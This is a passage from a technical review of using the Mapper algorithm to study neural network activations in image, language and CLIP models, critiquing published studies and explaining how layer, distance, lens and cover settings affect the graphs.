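Rathore and colleagues also looked at a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. In the last layer's graph, built with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, a node containing both horses and deer split into a branch of horses and a branch of deer. No earlier layer had such a clear fork. A different graph of the last layer, built with 100 intervals and 40% overlap, also had a fork between frogs and cats.

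These forks show classes that the dataset had already labelled and the network had learned to tell apart, with an accuracy of about 93%. The team goes too far in suggesting that the graph reveals the layer at which the network begins to distinguish horses from deer, because the lens is only the length of the vector. If horses and deer have vectors of similar length and their clouds touch, DBSCAN will put them in one node, even if a flat boundary would separate nearly all of them. A simple classifier trained on each layer's activations would better show when the distinction appears.

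The paper suggests that if two classes fork at some layer and the network still confuses them, an engineer could widen the later layers or add training images of those classes. Trying this would have been a good test of whether the forks matter, but the paper does not do so.

Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, studied the same kind of network in more detail. They used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with the L2 norm as the lens, 40 intervals and 25% overlap. They tuned the number of intervals and the overlap by hand and set the DBSCAN radius by the elbow method.

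At layer 16, the last convolutional layer, the graph had low-norm nodes of mixed classes at its centre and higher-norm branches that each held a single class. The separation faded towards the earlier layers. The shape makes sense because the vectors are fairly short where the layer responds weakly, which leaves less room for the classes to differ. But training is supposed to produce most of this structure, and the network had trained on these same images.

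The team also compared taking a single random patch from each image, as TopoAct had done, with taking every patch. The two graphs branched in similar ways, so sampling one patch seems safe for seeing large classes, but it's less reliable for small groups. If a fault affects 30 images and appears in only one of each image's 16 patches, random sampling will catch it in about two images, and DBSCAN with a minimum of five points would normally discard both patches as noise.

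Purvine and colleagues marked the foreground and background pixels of each image and selected the patches that depended most on one or the other. Classes were clearly separate at layers 15 and 16 even for the background patches, so the researchers infer that the background is probably important for telling classes apart. If so, the network may be relying on sky to recognise aeroplanes, and would make mistakes when an aeroplane is parked in front of a hangar.

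Another possible explanation is that a "background" patch contains plenty of information about the object, because each position in a deep layer receives information from a large part of the image. One could find out which explanation is right by replacing the backgrounds and running the images again.

Purvine and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of the images. The graph hardly changed with a little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1), and the classes blurred together as the noise grew. This shows that the graph is stable under small changes to the input, but it doesn't test the idea about backgrounds.

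To measure the separation, they defined the purity of a node as 1/c, where c is the number of classes in it. This is harsher than the usual measure, the share of points with the most common label. A node with 999 deer and one horse has a purity of 1/2, the same as a node with 500 of each. Average purity rose with depth for every way of choosing patches. Differences in node size could explain part of the rise, because a large node is more likely to contain a stray member of another class, and the radius differed from layer to layer.

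The graphs for the last layers of four networks trained on ImageNet, including InceptionV1 and AlexNet, had similar branches. So the pattern occurs in more than one network and dataset, but it reflects classes that were already known.

### Retraining on examples from the worst nodes

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify it. Adversarial training adds such examples to the training data to make the network more robust. In *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built Mapper graphs for networks trained this way and found that stronger attacks made the data harder to tell apart in activation space and lowered accuracy.

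Ballester and colleagues describe the two experiments. One used a simple network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the other used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both used a measure of purity based on entropy, which is high when labels are evenly mixed and zero when they are all the same:

$$\text{purity} = 1 - \frac{H(\text{labels in the node})}{H(\text{all labels equally common})}.$$

With ten classes, a node of 999 deer and one horse has a purity of 0.997, and a node with 500 of each has a purity of 0.70. In the MNIST experiment, stronger attacks produced more nodes with low accuracy, and impure nodes seemed to mark the boundaries between classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, stronger attacks lowered the average purity and the accuracy on test images.

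This is roughly what one would expect, since an attack that pushes images towards the wrong class will mix their activations with those of that class. The team then used misclassified examples from the low-accuracy nodes to refine the network. This improved accuracy marginally on MNIST and had no effect on CIFAR-10.

Extra training on examples selected with the graph had almost no effect. The low-accuracy nodes may still be meaningful, since a network can fail to learn from a real group of examples. ResNet-18 was also overfitting (doing well on its training data and worse on new images), which more training on selected examples may not cure. Even the small gain on MNIST is not clearly due to Mapper, because training on any misclassified examples might help a little. The right comparison is with training on the same number of misclassified examples picked without the graph.

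### Words in context

In BERT, a language model from 2018, a token's vector depends on the words around it. The later version of TopoAct, produced with the language-processing specialist Vivek Srikumar, applied Mapper to the vectors of about 82,000 tokens from 4,780 English sentences. BERT had not been trained on the distinctions the team was looking for.

In BERT's last layer, "me" and "my" began in the same chain of nodes and then separated. One "my" node also contained the sentence "I was riding on me bike", where "me" is dialect for "my". BERT had apparently grouped the word by its grammatical role rather than its spelling. In layer 9, uses of "in" split into two branches, one for time and one for place.

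Linguists already knew these distinctions, and Srikumar works on a project that catalogues the meanings of prepositions. The new finding was that BERT's activations reflect them. The "me bike" example is the most convincing because the graph put it somewhere that a simple sort by word would not, but it is only one sentence. A hundred more sentences in the same dialect would be easy to write and would show whether BERT does this reliably.

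Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied fine-tuning in *TopoBERT*. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general model to a particular task, and their main task was to assign prepositions to categories of meaning such as Time or Location. They saved BERT after every five updates and built a graph of every layer each time, using the L2 norm, 50 intervals, 50% overlap and a DBSCAN minimum of three points.

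Before fine-tuning, the graphs for layers 9 and 12 each had one long chain of mixed nodes and some isolated ones. Afterwards, they consisted of separate chains, most with a single category. Layer 1 hardly changed. Most of the improvement in purity came by update 70, although the model needed about 175 updates to converge.

As the paper acknowledges, earlier studies had found that fine-tuning changes the higher layers most and brings words of the same category closer together. The graphs show the same two effects, which is a useful check on the method but not a new finding.

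The team also found that average purity rose along with accuracy on validation examples, which the model had not trained on. At layer 9 the correlation was 0.930. Both quantities climb quickly at the start of training and then level off, and almost any two curves with that shape will have a high correlation. The correlation also comes from successive versions of one model, so it doesn't show whether purity could identify the better of two finished models.

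A second test is more relevant to finding failures. For each validation example, Rathore and colleagues found the nearest training example and looked up the purity of that training example's node. If the purity was high enough, they predicted that the model would classify the validation example correctly. They compared this rule with always predicting "correct", which is right about 80% of the time because that is the model's accuracy. The rule was right more often when it predicted "correct", but it missed some of the examples the model classified correctly.

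Mixed nodes help predict errors on new inputs, but the baseline they beat was very weak. The model's own confidence would probably beat that baseline too, and so might a count of how many of the 20 nearest training examples share a label. Until someone compares mixed nodes with these two measures, we can't say that the graph adds anything.

### A subgroup that nobody had labelled

The clearest case of an unlabelled subgroup is also in TopoBERT. In a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the prepositions in the category Identity formed a chain. At one end of the chain, the word "as" belonged to a clause at the start of the sentence. Further along, "as" appeared later in the sentence. The training labels did not distinguish the two uses.

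However, the chain might reflect only capital letters or word position, with no sensitivity to grammar. An "as" at the start of a sentence is usually capitalized, and RoBERTa treats "As" and "as" as different tokens. RoBERTa also receives information about each word's position. Putting "Yesterday," before each sentence and changing "As" to "as" would separate these explanations, but the paper does not report such a test.

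Other groups in the graphs involved confusion between labels. In layer 9 of BERT, partway through fine-tuning, one chain mixed the categories Cost, Possession and Theme. All of its sentences were about money. The model seemed to be grouping the words by topic instead of by the role of the preposition. This plausibly explains the error, and a table of confused labels wouldn't provide that explanation. A researcher could test it by replacing the money in each sentence with something else and keeping the grammar the same.

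In another example, a validation sentence labeled Topic attached to a Circumstance chain in the graph, and the model misclassified it as Circumstance. All the words in that part of the graph were "on", so the model may have relied too much on the word itself. Sorting the errors by word would also have had a good chance of revealing this.

### Following the same inputs between two networks

*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) compares networks whose activation vectors have different coordinates. It runs the same inputs through both networks, builds a graph for each, and connects a node in one graph to a node in the other whenever they share inputs. Clustering the combined graph then shows which regions match and which have split, merged or disappeared.

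Their language models were BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, and BERT-Tiny, which has about 4 million. Both are much smaller than the language models in general use in 2026. The task was again to classify prepositions, this time with 57 categories and 4,872 annotated words. Other researchers have applied Mapper to an offensive-language classifier and to sparse autoencoder features.

After two epochs, or passes through the training data, one component of BERT-base's graph mixed two uses of "like", as in "it seems like it's healthier" and "I felt like I was in heaven". The model's accuracy on these words was 64.5%. After six epochs, the two uses had separated and accuracy was 100%. The team apparently measured accuracy on the same annotated words it used for fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may be memorisation.

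BERT-Tiny never fully learned the distinction. Three categories of "like" remained mixed in its graph, and the model got only 58% of them right, compared with 100% for BERT-base. Yan and colleagues suggest that training for small models should concentrate on difficult cases like this. The weakness is real, but it involves only one word, and computing accuracy for each word would have revealed it without a graph. They also note that mixed regions can still produce correct predictions, so a mixed component is only a reason to look at the errors.

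Some comparisons confirmed what earlier work had suggested about layers. In layer 3 of BERT-base, components grouped occurrences of the same word regardless of meaning, and by layer 12 they grouped words by category. The team also saw the category Identity split from one component into three between epochs 2 and 6, and suggests that this may be a sign of overfitting. The split could equally come from a change in the clustering radius, which the team sets separately each time by the elbow method. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would help distinguish the two explanations.

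In the same paper, Yan and colleagues study CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space, so that a photograph is close to its caption. They built one graph from the image vectors of 5,000 photographs and another from the vectors of their captions. For example, photographs of a woman with a fire hydrant were grouped with other photographs of women in the image graph, while their captions were grouped with captions about hydrants in the caption graph.

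The graph revealed this difference, which no label in the dataset describes. It suggests that CLIP gives more weight to the person in the photograph and to the hydrant in the caption, at least for this group. The team did not test this by changing the inputs, although it would be simple to delete the words "fire hydrant" from the captions or paint the hydrant out of the photographs. The dataset also lists the objects in each photograph, so one could check the result without Mapper by measuring the average distances between the three groups.

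Another node contained photographs of buses and trains with poorly fitting captions. Some captions added details that were not visible, such as a bus stopping to pick up passengers. The lens was the distance between each photograph and its caption, so sorting the 5,000 pairs by that distance would also have put the worst matches first.

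## Choosing the activations, the distance and the lens

A network produces far too many activation vectors to use at once. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 produces 196 for every image, and BERT produces one for every token at each of its 12 layers. An analyst has to choose which vectors to record, how to measure the distance between them, and which lens to slice them by. Making any of these choices poorly can hide a small group before clustering starts.

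### Layer

Different layers group the same inputs by different properties. In layer 3 of BERT, Rathore and colleagues found a node of general adjectives that split into words about size, such as "bigger", and words about quality, such as "better". In layer 9, uses of "water" partly separated into those about the sea, cooking and the weather. Inputs that share an odd spelling are therefore more likely to group together in an early layer, and inputs that share an odd meaning in a later one.

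The last layer is a natural choice because the model's answer comes straight from it. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) uses it for that reason to study a classifier of offensive tweets. But failures may be hardest to find there. Suppose a scanner's mark makes a model mistake thirty X-rays of sick patients for healthy ones. In the last layer, these X-rays may lie among those of healthy patients, since that is what produces the wrong answer. The mark might still set them apart in a middle layer.

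An analyst who already knows the groups can measure which layer separates them best. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for groups of depression symptoms, at every layer from 0 to 62. This measurement requires labels, which an unknown group doesn't have, so it is more practical to choose a few layers in advance. Each extra graph increases the chance of finding a branch by accident.

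In language models, as in InceptionV1, each layer needs its own clustering radius. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) points out that in the standard transformer, the vectors in this stream get longer with depth.

### Token or patch position

In a language model that writes text from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt, so it is a sensible choice for comparing prompts. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* uses it to look for harmful prompts. But the model also uses this vector to predict the next word, so prompts may group by how they end. Ending every prompt with the same words reduces this problem.

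The first token is a bad choice of activation to graph. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model, the first token's vector becomes hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the others at layer 7. Through the following layers it points in nearly the same direction whatever the input, so a graph of these vectors would show almost nothing about the inputs.

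Averaging the activations over all the tokens gives each prompt a single vector, but it dilutes anything local. If one token in 200 is strange, the average moves by only 1/200 of the difference between that token's activation and an ordinary one. The average also includes the first token's oversized activation. Suppose that activation has norm 10,000 in every prompt and the others have norm 10. The average then has a norm of about 500 for a prompt of 20 tokens and about 50 for a prompt of 200, so a graph with the norm as its lens would mostly sort the prompts by length. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

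There is no established way to measure the distance between prompts of different lengths, according to *Interpretable Symptom Vectors*. The paper tests four distances, each with and without scaling the vectors to length 1. Two compare averages. A third, the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement needed to turn one prompt's set of tokens into the other's, so it detects differences that would cancel out in an average.

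For images, analysts have mostly taken either one random patch or every patch from each image. In experiments that did not use Mapper, Purvine and colleagues took the patch with the largest activation norm. This favours whatever the layer responds to most strongly, so the point cloud may leave out faults that show up as weak responses.

### Several vectors from one input

Rathore and colleagues' BERT graphs contain 81,857 tokens, or about 17 per sentence. These aren't 81,857 independent observations. Tokens in one sentence share a topic and an author, and BERT mixes information between them. Neighbouring patches of an image similarly depend on many of the same pixels. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

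$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of vectors, $m$ the number per input and $\rho$ the correlation between vectors from the same input. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the BERT sample would be worth about 9,000 independent tokens. The formula is for estimating averages, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens to a graph.

The dependence matters most when someone checks which inputs the model got wrong. Suppose the model misclassifies 5% of documents, and a node contains 40 tokens, all from misclassified documents. If the tokens came from 40 different documents, this would be practically impossible by chance. If they came from only two, the probability would be 1 in 400, and a graph with several hundred nodes could easily contain such a node. One should therefore count inputs instead of vectors, and keep all vectors from one input together when setting data aside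 for a later test.

About 11,000 of the BERT tokens were punctuation marks. Dropping them would make the graph easier to read but would also remove any group that is unusual because of its punctuation.

### Number of inputs

If a failure affects one input in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 contains five cases on average, which is the minimum that Rathore and colleagues set for DBSCAN. The chance of getting fewer than five is 44%, and it falls to 3% with 10,000 inputs. But slicing divides the group. If ten cases fall evenly into three slices with little overlap, each slice has only three or four. DBSCAN then discards them as noise, or merges them with ordinary points if enough of those lie close by. Aiming for 50 or 100 cases would be safer, which means 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

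Computing power also limits the sample size. Rathore and colleagues needed 15 to 30 minutes per layer for 300,000 vectors, on servers with at least 128 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory. They say they can't verify that 300,000 vectors are enough to reconstruct the shape of the activation space. Drawing a second sample and checking whether the same group appears is a more direct test than any rule about sample size.

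### A few very large coordinates

The vectors inside language models often contain a few enormous values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a massive activation as a value above 100 that is at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 values qualified. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest value was 7,000, while the median was about 0.3. The problem persists in newer models, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes these values as pervasive.

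Suppose two vectors of 4,096 numbers differ by 7,000 in one coordinate and by 0.3 in each of the others. The squared Euclidean distance is

$$7000^2 + 4095 \times 0.3^2 \approx 49{,}000{,}000 + 369.$$

One coordinate supplies more than 99.999% of the total. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* uses Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences without squaring them, but the large coordinate would still supply 85% of that sum.

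The norm has the same problem. A vector of 4,096 numbers of size 0.3 has a length of about 19, and one with a massive value has a length of about 7,000. If we divide the range from 0 to 7,000 into 70 equal intervals, each is 100 wide and every ordinary token lands in the lowest one, so the lens only separates the tokens with massive values from the rest.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that these values usually occur in the same few coordinates, and on the first token, punctuation that separates phrases, or words with little meaning such as "and" and "of". Models vary, and the team found none in one version of OLMo-2 when the text began with the usual start token. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also reports them in image models. In vision transformers they appear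 in the token used to summarise an image, whereas in ResNet-18 they grow gradually with depth. An analyst should therefore plot the largest coordinates before building any graph. The analyst should also check the storage format, because values in Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, and become infinities when stored in it.

Removing these coordinates from the distance usually loses little information about the input. Owen and colleagues found that setting the massive values in LLaMA-2-7B to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.13 to almost 9,000, while setting them to their average left it at 5.13. The model needs these values, but they are nearly the same for every text. An input with an abnormal massive value would be an interesting exception, but a list of those values would be enough to find it without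 a graph.

### When cosine distance helps

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Cosine distance ignores the lengths of vectors, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 0 apart in cosine distance but 5 apart in Euclidean distance. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* argues for comparing angles because, on a common view of language models, a vector's direction encodes a concept and its length encodes how strongly the concept is present. A group of inputs that express the same unusual concept with different strengths would be close together in cosine distance but might be far apart in Euclidean distance. However, cosine distance can't separate out inputs that are unusual only in how strongly they express a concept.

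Cosine distance does not solve the problem of large coordinates, and it makes the problem worse when the large value is the same in every vector. If every vector has 7,000 in one coordinate, that coordinate adds nothing to the Euclidean distances, but it makes all the vectors point in almost the same direction. Two vectors that would otherwise be at right angles and have lengths of about 19 then have a cosine distance of less than 0.00001, so any ordinary clustering radius would put everything in one cluster.

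Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much single coordinates dominate cosine similarity in four older language models. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, similarities recomputed without one coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original similarities. The dominant coordinates mostly tracked full stops and the first position in the text. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing them barely changed the models' predictions. A Mapper graph built on distances dominated by such coordinates could therefore show branches that have almost nothing to do with what the model does.

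Their best remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning in nearly every layer they tested. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a lot. Subtracting the mean may help more in some newer models, since *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that where massive activations are strong, the mean vector is concentrated on them.

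Standardising also amplifies rare signals. If a coordinate is zero for all but one input in 1,000, those few inputs end up about 32 standard deviations from the mean. This helps when the inputs belong to a real group, but it amplifies a single corrupted input just as much. Scaling every vector to length 1, another common step, makes Euclidean distance rank pairs exactly as cosine distance does. It also makes every norm equal, so a norm lens has to be computed before scaling.

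### Raw activations or sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a type of phrase, while single coordinates of the raw vector often don't.

Carlsson's group has argued that applying Mapper to a language model's raw activations or weights gives limited insight, and that researchers need tools such as sparse autoencoders. The group didn't publish a side-by-side comparison of the two approaches. The BERT graphs that separated "me" from "my" show that raw activations can be informative, at least in small models.

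To show the alternative, the group used a variant of Mapper with cosine similarity to graph the features of GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. One chain in the largest component ran from features for phrases like "attributed to", through verbs such as "connect" and "belong", to phrases like "in conjunction with". In another graph, a flare ran from general social and political concepts to the names of particular people and organisations. This trend is weaker than it sounds, because the group described only selected features from each node. The node with the names also held many features for mathematics and programming, and an intermediate node had some for sports and video games.

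A follow-up comment, posted with the code, reported a more useful discovery. The graph had a large group of "previous token" features, which respond to the word before the current one, and automatic explanations had mislabelled most of them. A language model writes these explanations by looking at the words on which a feature is active, so it can easily miss that the cause is one word earlier. The graph grouped features that their labels would have separated. The comment gave no count. It suggested that a single component of the model might produce or use these features, but this was untested.

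The same caution applies to graphs that rely on the labels. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about 65,000 features per layer of Gemma-2-2b and kept only those whose automatic explanations resembled a chosen list of concepts. They then built graphs with Ball Mapper, which covers the data with balls and needs no lens. One node, between the regions for food and animals, held features for sugar, honey and bees. They call their dependence on the explanations a key limitation. A mislabelled feature would be missing from such a graph or would appear under the wrong concept.

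In all these graphs the points are features, so a small cluster is a set of similar directions, not a set of unusual inputs. One can still colour each node by how active its features are on average for a given set of inputs, and compare failures with successes. This helps describe a group of inputs that is already known, but it can't discover one, because the inputs have to be chosen before the colouring.

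To search for unusual inputs, the analyst has to make each input a point again, with its feature activations as coordinates. A rare feature that marks a failure would then have little influence on the distance between inputs unless the analyst gave rare features more weight. For example, if two inputs each have 50 equally active features and share only one, their cosine similarity is 0.02. The autoencoder may also have no feature for the failure if its training data included too few examples of it.

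### What each lens brings out

Mapper uses the lens to choose which points to compare, then clusters those points. A small group can therefore separate from the rest even if the lens gives it the same value as everything else. Suppose two large, tight classes of equal size lie at −10 and 10 on a line, with a tiny group at 0. If the lens is each point's average distance to the others, its value is about 10 for every point, so all the points fall in one slice. Clustering with a radius of 1 still finds three groups.

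A trail of intermediate points may join the small group to the main body, as in a flare. The group then separates only if the trail falls into different slices. If the lens gives the group and the trail the same value, every slice that contains the group also contains the trail, and they stay joined. A lens can also hide the group by spreading it over so many slices that none has enough of its members to form a cluster.

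| Lens | Value it gives a vector x | Groups it tends to bring out | Groups it can bury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | $\lVert x\rVert$ | Unusually strong or weak responses | Those with ordinary strength |
| First principal component | $u_1 \cdot x$, where $u_1$ is the direction of greatest variance | Those at either end of the main trend | Those that differ in a minor direction |
| Distance from the rest | Average or largest distance to the other points | Those on the outskirts | Those lying between large classes |
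| Density | $\sum_y e^{-d(x,y)^2/\epsilon}$, up to a constant | Sparse regions, or tight batches of near-duplicates | Those as crowded as their surroundings |
| Class direction | Position along the line joining two class averages | Borderline inputs and those on the wrong side | Those that differ in ways unrelated to the classes |
| Model output | For example, the probability of the predicted class | Hesitant predictions | Confident errors |
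| Random direction | $r \cdot x$, where $r$ is a random direction of length 1 | None in particular | Most small groups |

The principal component is by far the most common lens across all fields, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (2025). It is risky for raw language-model activations, because a coordinate with very large values that vary between tokens will be the direction of greatest variance. The lens would then mostly pick out first tokens and full stops.

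Some lenses with different names give much the same information. For Euclidean distance, a point's average squared distance to all the points equals its squared distance from their mean plus a constant. Subtracting the mean and taking the norm therefore orders the points the same way as average squared distance, without computing every pairwise distance. For a bell-shaped cloud, density gives roughly the reverse ordering, as *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) notes. This relationship can fail when there are several clusters, because a sparse region between them may lie near the overall mean.

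The density lens also depends on the width ε. Thirty near-identical inputs have a high density when ε is small, because each has 29 very close neighbours. When ε is large enough to cover much of the cloud, the same inputs can have a low density if they lie away from the main body. Both a small and a large ε are worth trying, because the model could be failing on a tight group or on one far from the main body.

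The class direction and the model output are the lenses most closely related to errors. The class direction needs labels and handles only two classes at a time, so a classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 possible directions. If the lens is the model's confidence, confident errors fall in the top slice with most of the correct answers, and only the clustering can separate them.

A random direction is mainly useful as a control. In 1,024 dimensions, projecting onto one typically shrinks the gap between two groups to about 1/32 of its size, so this lens rarely puts them in different slices. If a group appears with random lenses as well as the chosen one, it probably doesn't depend on the choice of lens. Rair and colleagues included two random directions among their six lenses. After fine-tuning, the share of tweets discarded as noise ranged from 2% to 27%, depending on the lens and the tweets.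 *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (2020) proposes drawing many random lenses and scoring the graphs they produce. That would reduce the guesswork in choosing a lens, but the groups found this way would need checking on new inputs.

### Why ten lenses are too many

Combining lenses can help because each one misses something, but the size of the cover grows exponentially with the number of lenses. The cover has one box for every combination of intervals, so $n$ intervals on each of $k$ lenses give $n^k$ boxes. Ten intervals on each of ten lenses give ten billion boxes.

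If 300,000 points were spread evenly, two lenses would leave 3,000 points in each box and five lenses would leave three. Ten lenses would leave one point for every 33,000 boxes. Overlapping the intervals doesn't solve this. If each interval shares 25% of its length with the next, a point lies in 1.33 intervals per lens on average, or about 18 boxes with ten lenses. That gives around five million memberships for ten billion boxes.

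Real activations are not spread evenly, so some boxes would hold many points. But when *Topological structure of complex predictions* tried using a model's class probabilities as lenses in this way, most of the graphs broke into tiny components or single points. Its method therefore splits the data on one lens at a time. Rair and colleagues note that most implementations use no more than three lenses. Even three may be too many for a group of 30 inputs, because splitting the group across a few boxes can leave each part too small to cluster. Building a separate graph for each lens keeps more points in each slice, and the analyst can then check whether the same inputs group together in more than one graph.

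## Choosing the cover and the clustering, and how much the graph changes

After choosing the activations, the distance and the lens, an analyst must still set four numbers: how many intervals to use, how much they overlap, how close two points must be to share a cluster, and how many points a cluster needs. Changing any of these can join a small group to the main body, split the group or remove it from the graph.

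### The length of the intervals

Suppose the lens values cover a range of length R, and the analyst wants t equal intervals that each share a fraction p of their length with the next. Laid end to end, t intervals of length ℓ would cover tℓ, but each of the t − 1 overlaps takes away pℓ. Setting the remainder equal to R gives

$$\ell = \frac{R}{t-(t-1)p}.$$

In the thirteen-point example, the range is 10, t is 3 and p is 0.25, so each interval has length 10/2.5 = 4.

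If the lens values are evenly spread, a point lies in tℓ/R intervals on average. With 40 intervals and 30% overlap, the average is about 1.4, with about 41% of the points in two intervals and the rest in one. With 25 intervals and 80% overlap, the average is about 4.3, and every point away from the ends lies in five intervals.

These repeated memberships create the edges, but they also give neighbouring nodes many of the same inputs. At 4.3 intervals per point, thirty misclassified inputs appear about 129 times across the graph's nodes. A chain of five nodes with high error rates may therefore be the same thirty inputs counted several times.

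More overlap also makes the intervals wider. With no overlap, each of 25 intervals covers 4% of the range, but with 80% overlap each covers 17%, about the same as each of six intervals without overlap. Wider intervals are less likely to split a small group. If a group's lens values span no more than pℓ, the width of one overlap, at least one interval contains the whole group. This width is about 14% of the range for 25 intervals with 80% overlap, but only 1.1% for 40 intervals with 30% overlap.

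Papers also define "gain", a term for the overlap, differently. Carrière and colleagues use it for the fraction p, which they keep below 1/2. Topaz (2026) ran simulations with a gain of 2.0 in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, and that value can't be a fraction of an interval's length. Anyone who copies settings from a paper should check its definition first.

### The thirteen points again

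The original graph of the thirteen points had a path of three nodes for the long row and a separate pair of nodes for the small group. This is what happens to it if we change one setting at a time:

| Setting changed | Nodes | Components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | The small group is separate |
| Linking distance 5 instead of 1.5 | 3 | 1 | The small group disappears into the path |
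| Linking distance below 1 | 19 | 13 | Every point is its own component |
| No overlap | 5 | 5 | The path breaks, and the small group splits into one point and two |
| Six intervals instead of three | 9 | 5 | The path breaks in two places |
| DBSCAN, at least 3 points | 4 | 2 | The small group keeps only one node |
| DBSCAN, at least 4 points | 0 | 0 | Every point is noise |

With a linking distance of 5, the points (6,0) and (6,5) are just close enough to link, so each slice becomes a single cluster. Any linking distance of at least 1 but less than 5 gives the original graph. If the slices don't overlap, the graph has no edges.

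Six intervals at the same 25% overlap break the path. The intervals are now 2.1 long, so they overlap by only 0.53. Neighbouring points on the long row are 1 apart, so some of the overlaps fall between two points and contain neither. The graph therefore has three pieces, although the long row hasn't changed.

The last two rows use DBSCAN with a radius of 1.5 and count each point as one of its own neighbours. With a minimum of three neighbours, the two upper points in the middle slice become noise, but the third slice contains all three upper points and keeps them as a cluster. With a minimum of four, every point becomes noise, including those in the long row of points, because no point has more than two others within 1.5.

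The original version of Mapper could choose the linking distance automatically. As Topaz describes it, single linkage merges the closest clusters first and stops at the first gap in a histogram of the merging distances. In the middle slice of our example, five merges happen at distance 1 and the last at distance 5, so this rule would separate the two groups without our having to set the linking distance to 1.5. Activations rarely have such a clean gap, though, and we would still have to choose the number of histogram bins.

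### What each setting does to larger data

More intervals make the slices thinner, which lengthens paths and separates components. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues show this in *Explainable Mapper* for the last layer of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify prepositions by meaning. With 20 intervals, three categories (SocialRel, Originator and Agent) are in one component. With 50, Originator separates from the other two, and with 80 all three are nearly separate.

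People often interpret a mixed component as a sign that the model confuses the categories in it. Yan and colleagues also built a graph of the last layer with Ball Mapper, and the three categories again shared a component. They suggest that the model has difficulty distinguishing the categories, but the mixing could equally come from a coarse cover, since the 80-interval graph nearly separates them. The model's accuracy on those words would be better evidence of whether it has this difficulty.

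More overlap adds edges and makes paths less likely to break. Above 50%, it also connects nodes from non-neighbouring intervals. At 80%, up to five clusters can share a single point, and the graph has an edge between each pair. Such a dense patch of edges comes from the cover and reveals little about the data.

A poorly chosen clustering radius can remove whole structures from the graph. Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019), in *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms*, varied the radius on 5,000 noisy points from two circles, one inside the other, using 17 intervals, 35% overlap and DBSCAN. As the radius rose to 0.09, small spurious components disappeared and both circles remained visible. Above 0.1 the inner circle began to lose detail, at about 0.32 it disappeared from the graph, and at about 0.45 the two circles began to merge. If some slices are much more crowded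 than others, no single radius suits them all, because a radius large enough to keep a sparse flare connected may merge two groups in a dense core.

The minimum cluster size determines which points become noise. A point disappears from the graph only if DBSCAN discards it in every slice that contains it. Points near the edge of a slice are more likely to be discarded because some of their neighbours lie just outside it. More overlap helps because the next slice may contain both the point and those neighbours. The graph doesn't show discarded points, so anyone looking for rare failures should list the noise points and compare their error rate with that of the rest.

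### What the theorems guarantee

The position of the intervals determines which branches and loops of the Reeb graph survive in the Mapper graph. Carrière and Oudot also use it, together with each feature's span (the range of its lens values), to measure how stable the feature is. A feature that only just survives is unstable, because a small change in the lens or the cover can remove it.

The bottleneck distance measures the difference between two graphs by pairing up their features. A feature can stay unpaired, which counts as a mismatch of half its span. The distance is the largest mismatch under the best pairing. For a continuous space, the bottleneck distance between the Reeb graph and the Mapper graph is at most the interval length r. A branch or loop that spans more than 2r must therefore appear in the Mapper graph, because leaving it unpaired would give a mismatch greater than r.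 With 40 intervals at 30% overlap, 2r is about 7% of the lens range, and features shorter than that may be missing.

With a finite sample, some error also comes from the gaps between points. Carrière and colleagues prove a bound for single linkage with linking distance δ and overlap fraction g, under three conditions:

1. The linking distance is small compared with how sharply the underlying shape bends and how close separate parts of it come to each other. Formally, δ is at most a quarter of the shape's reach and a quarter of its convexity radius.
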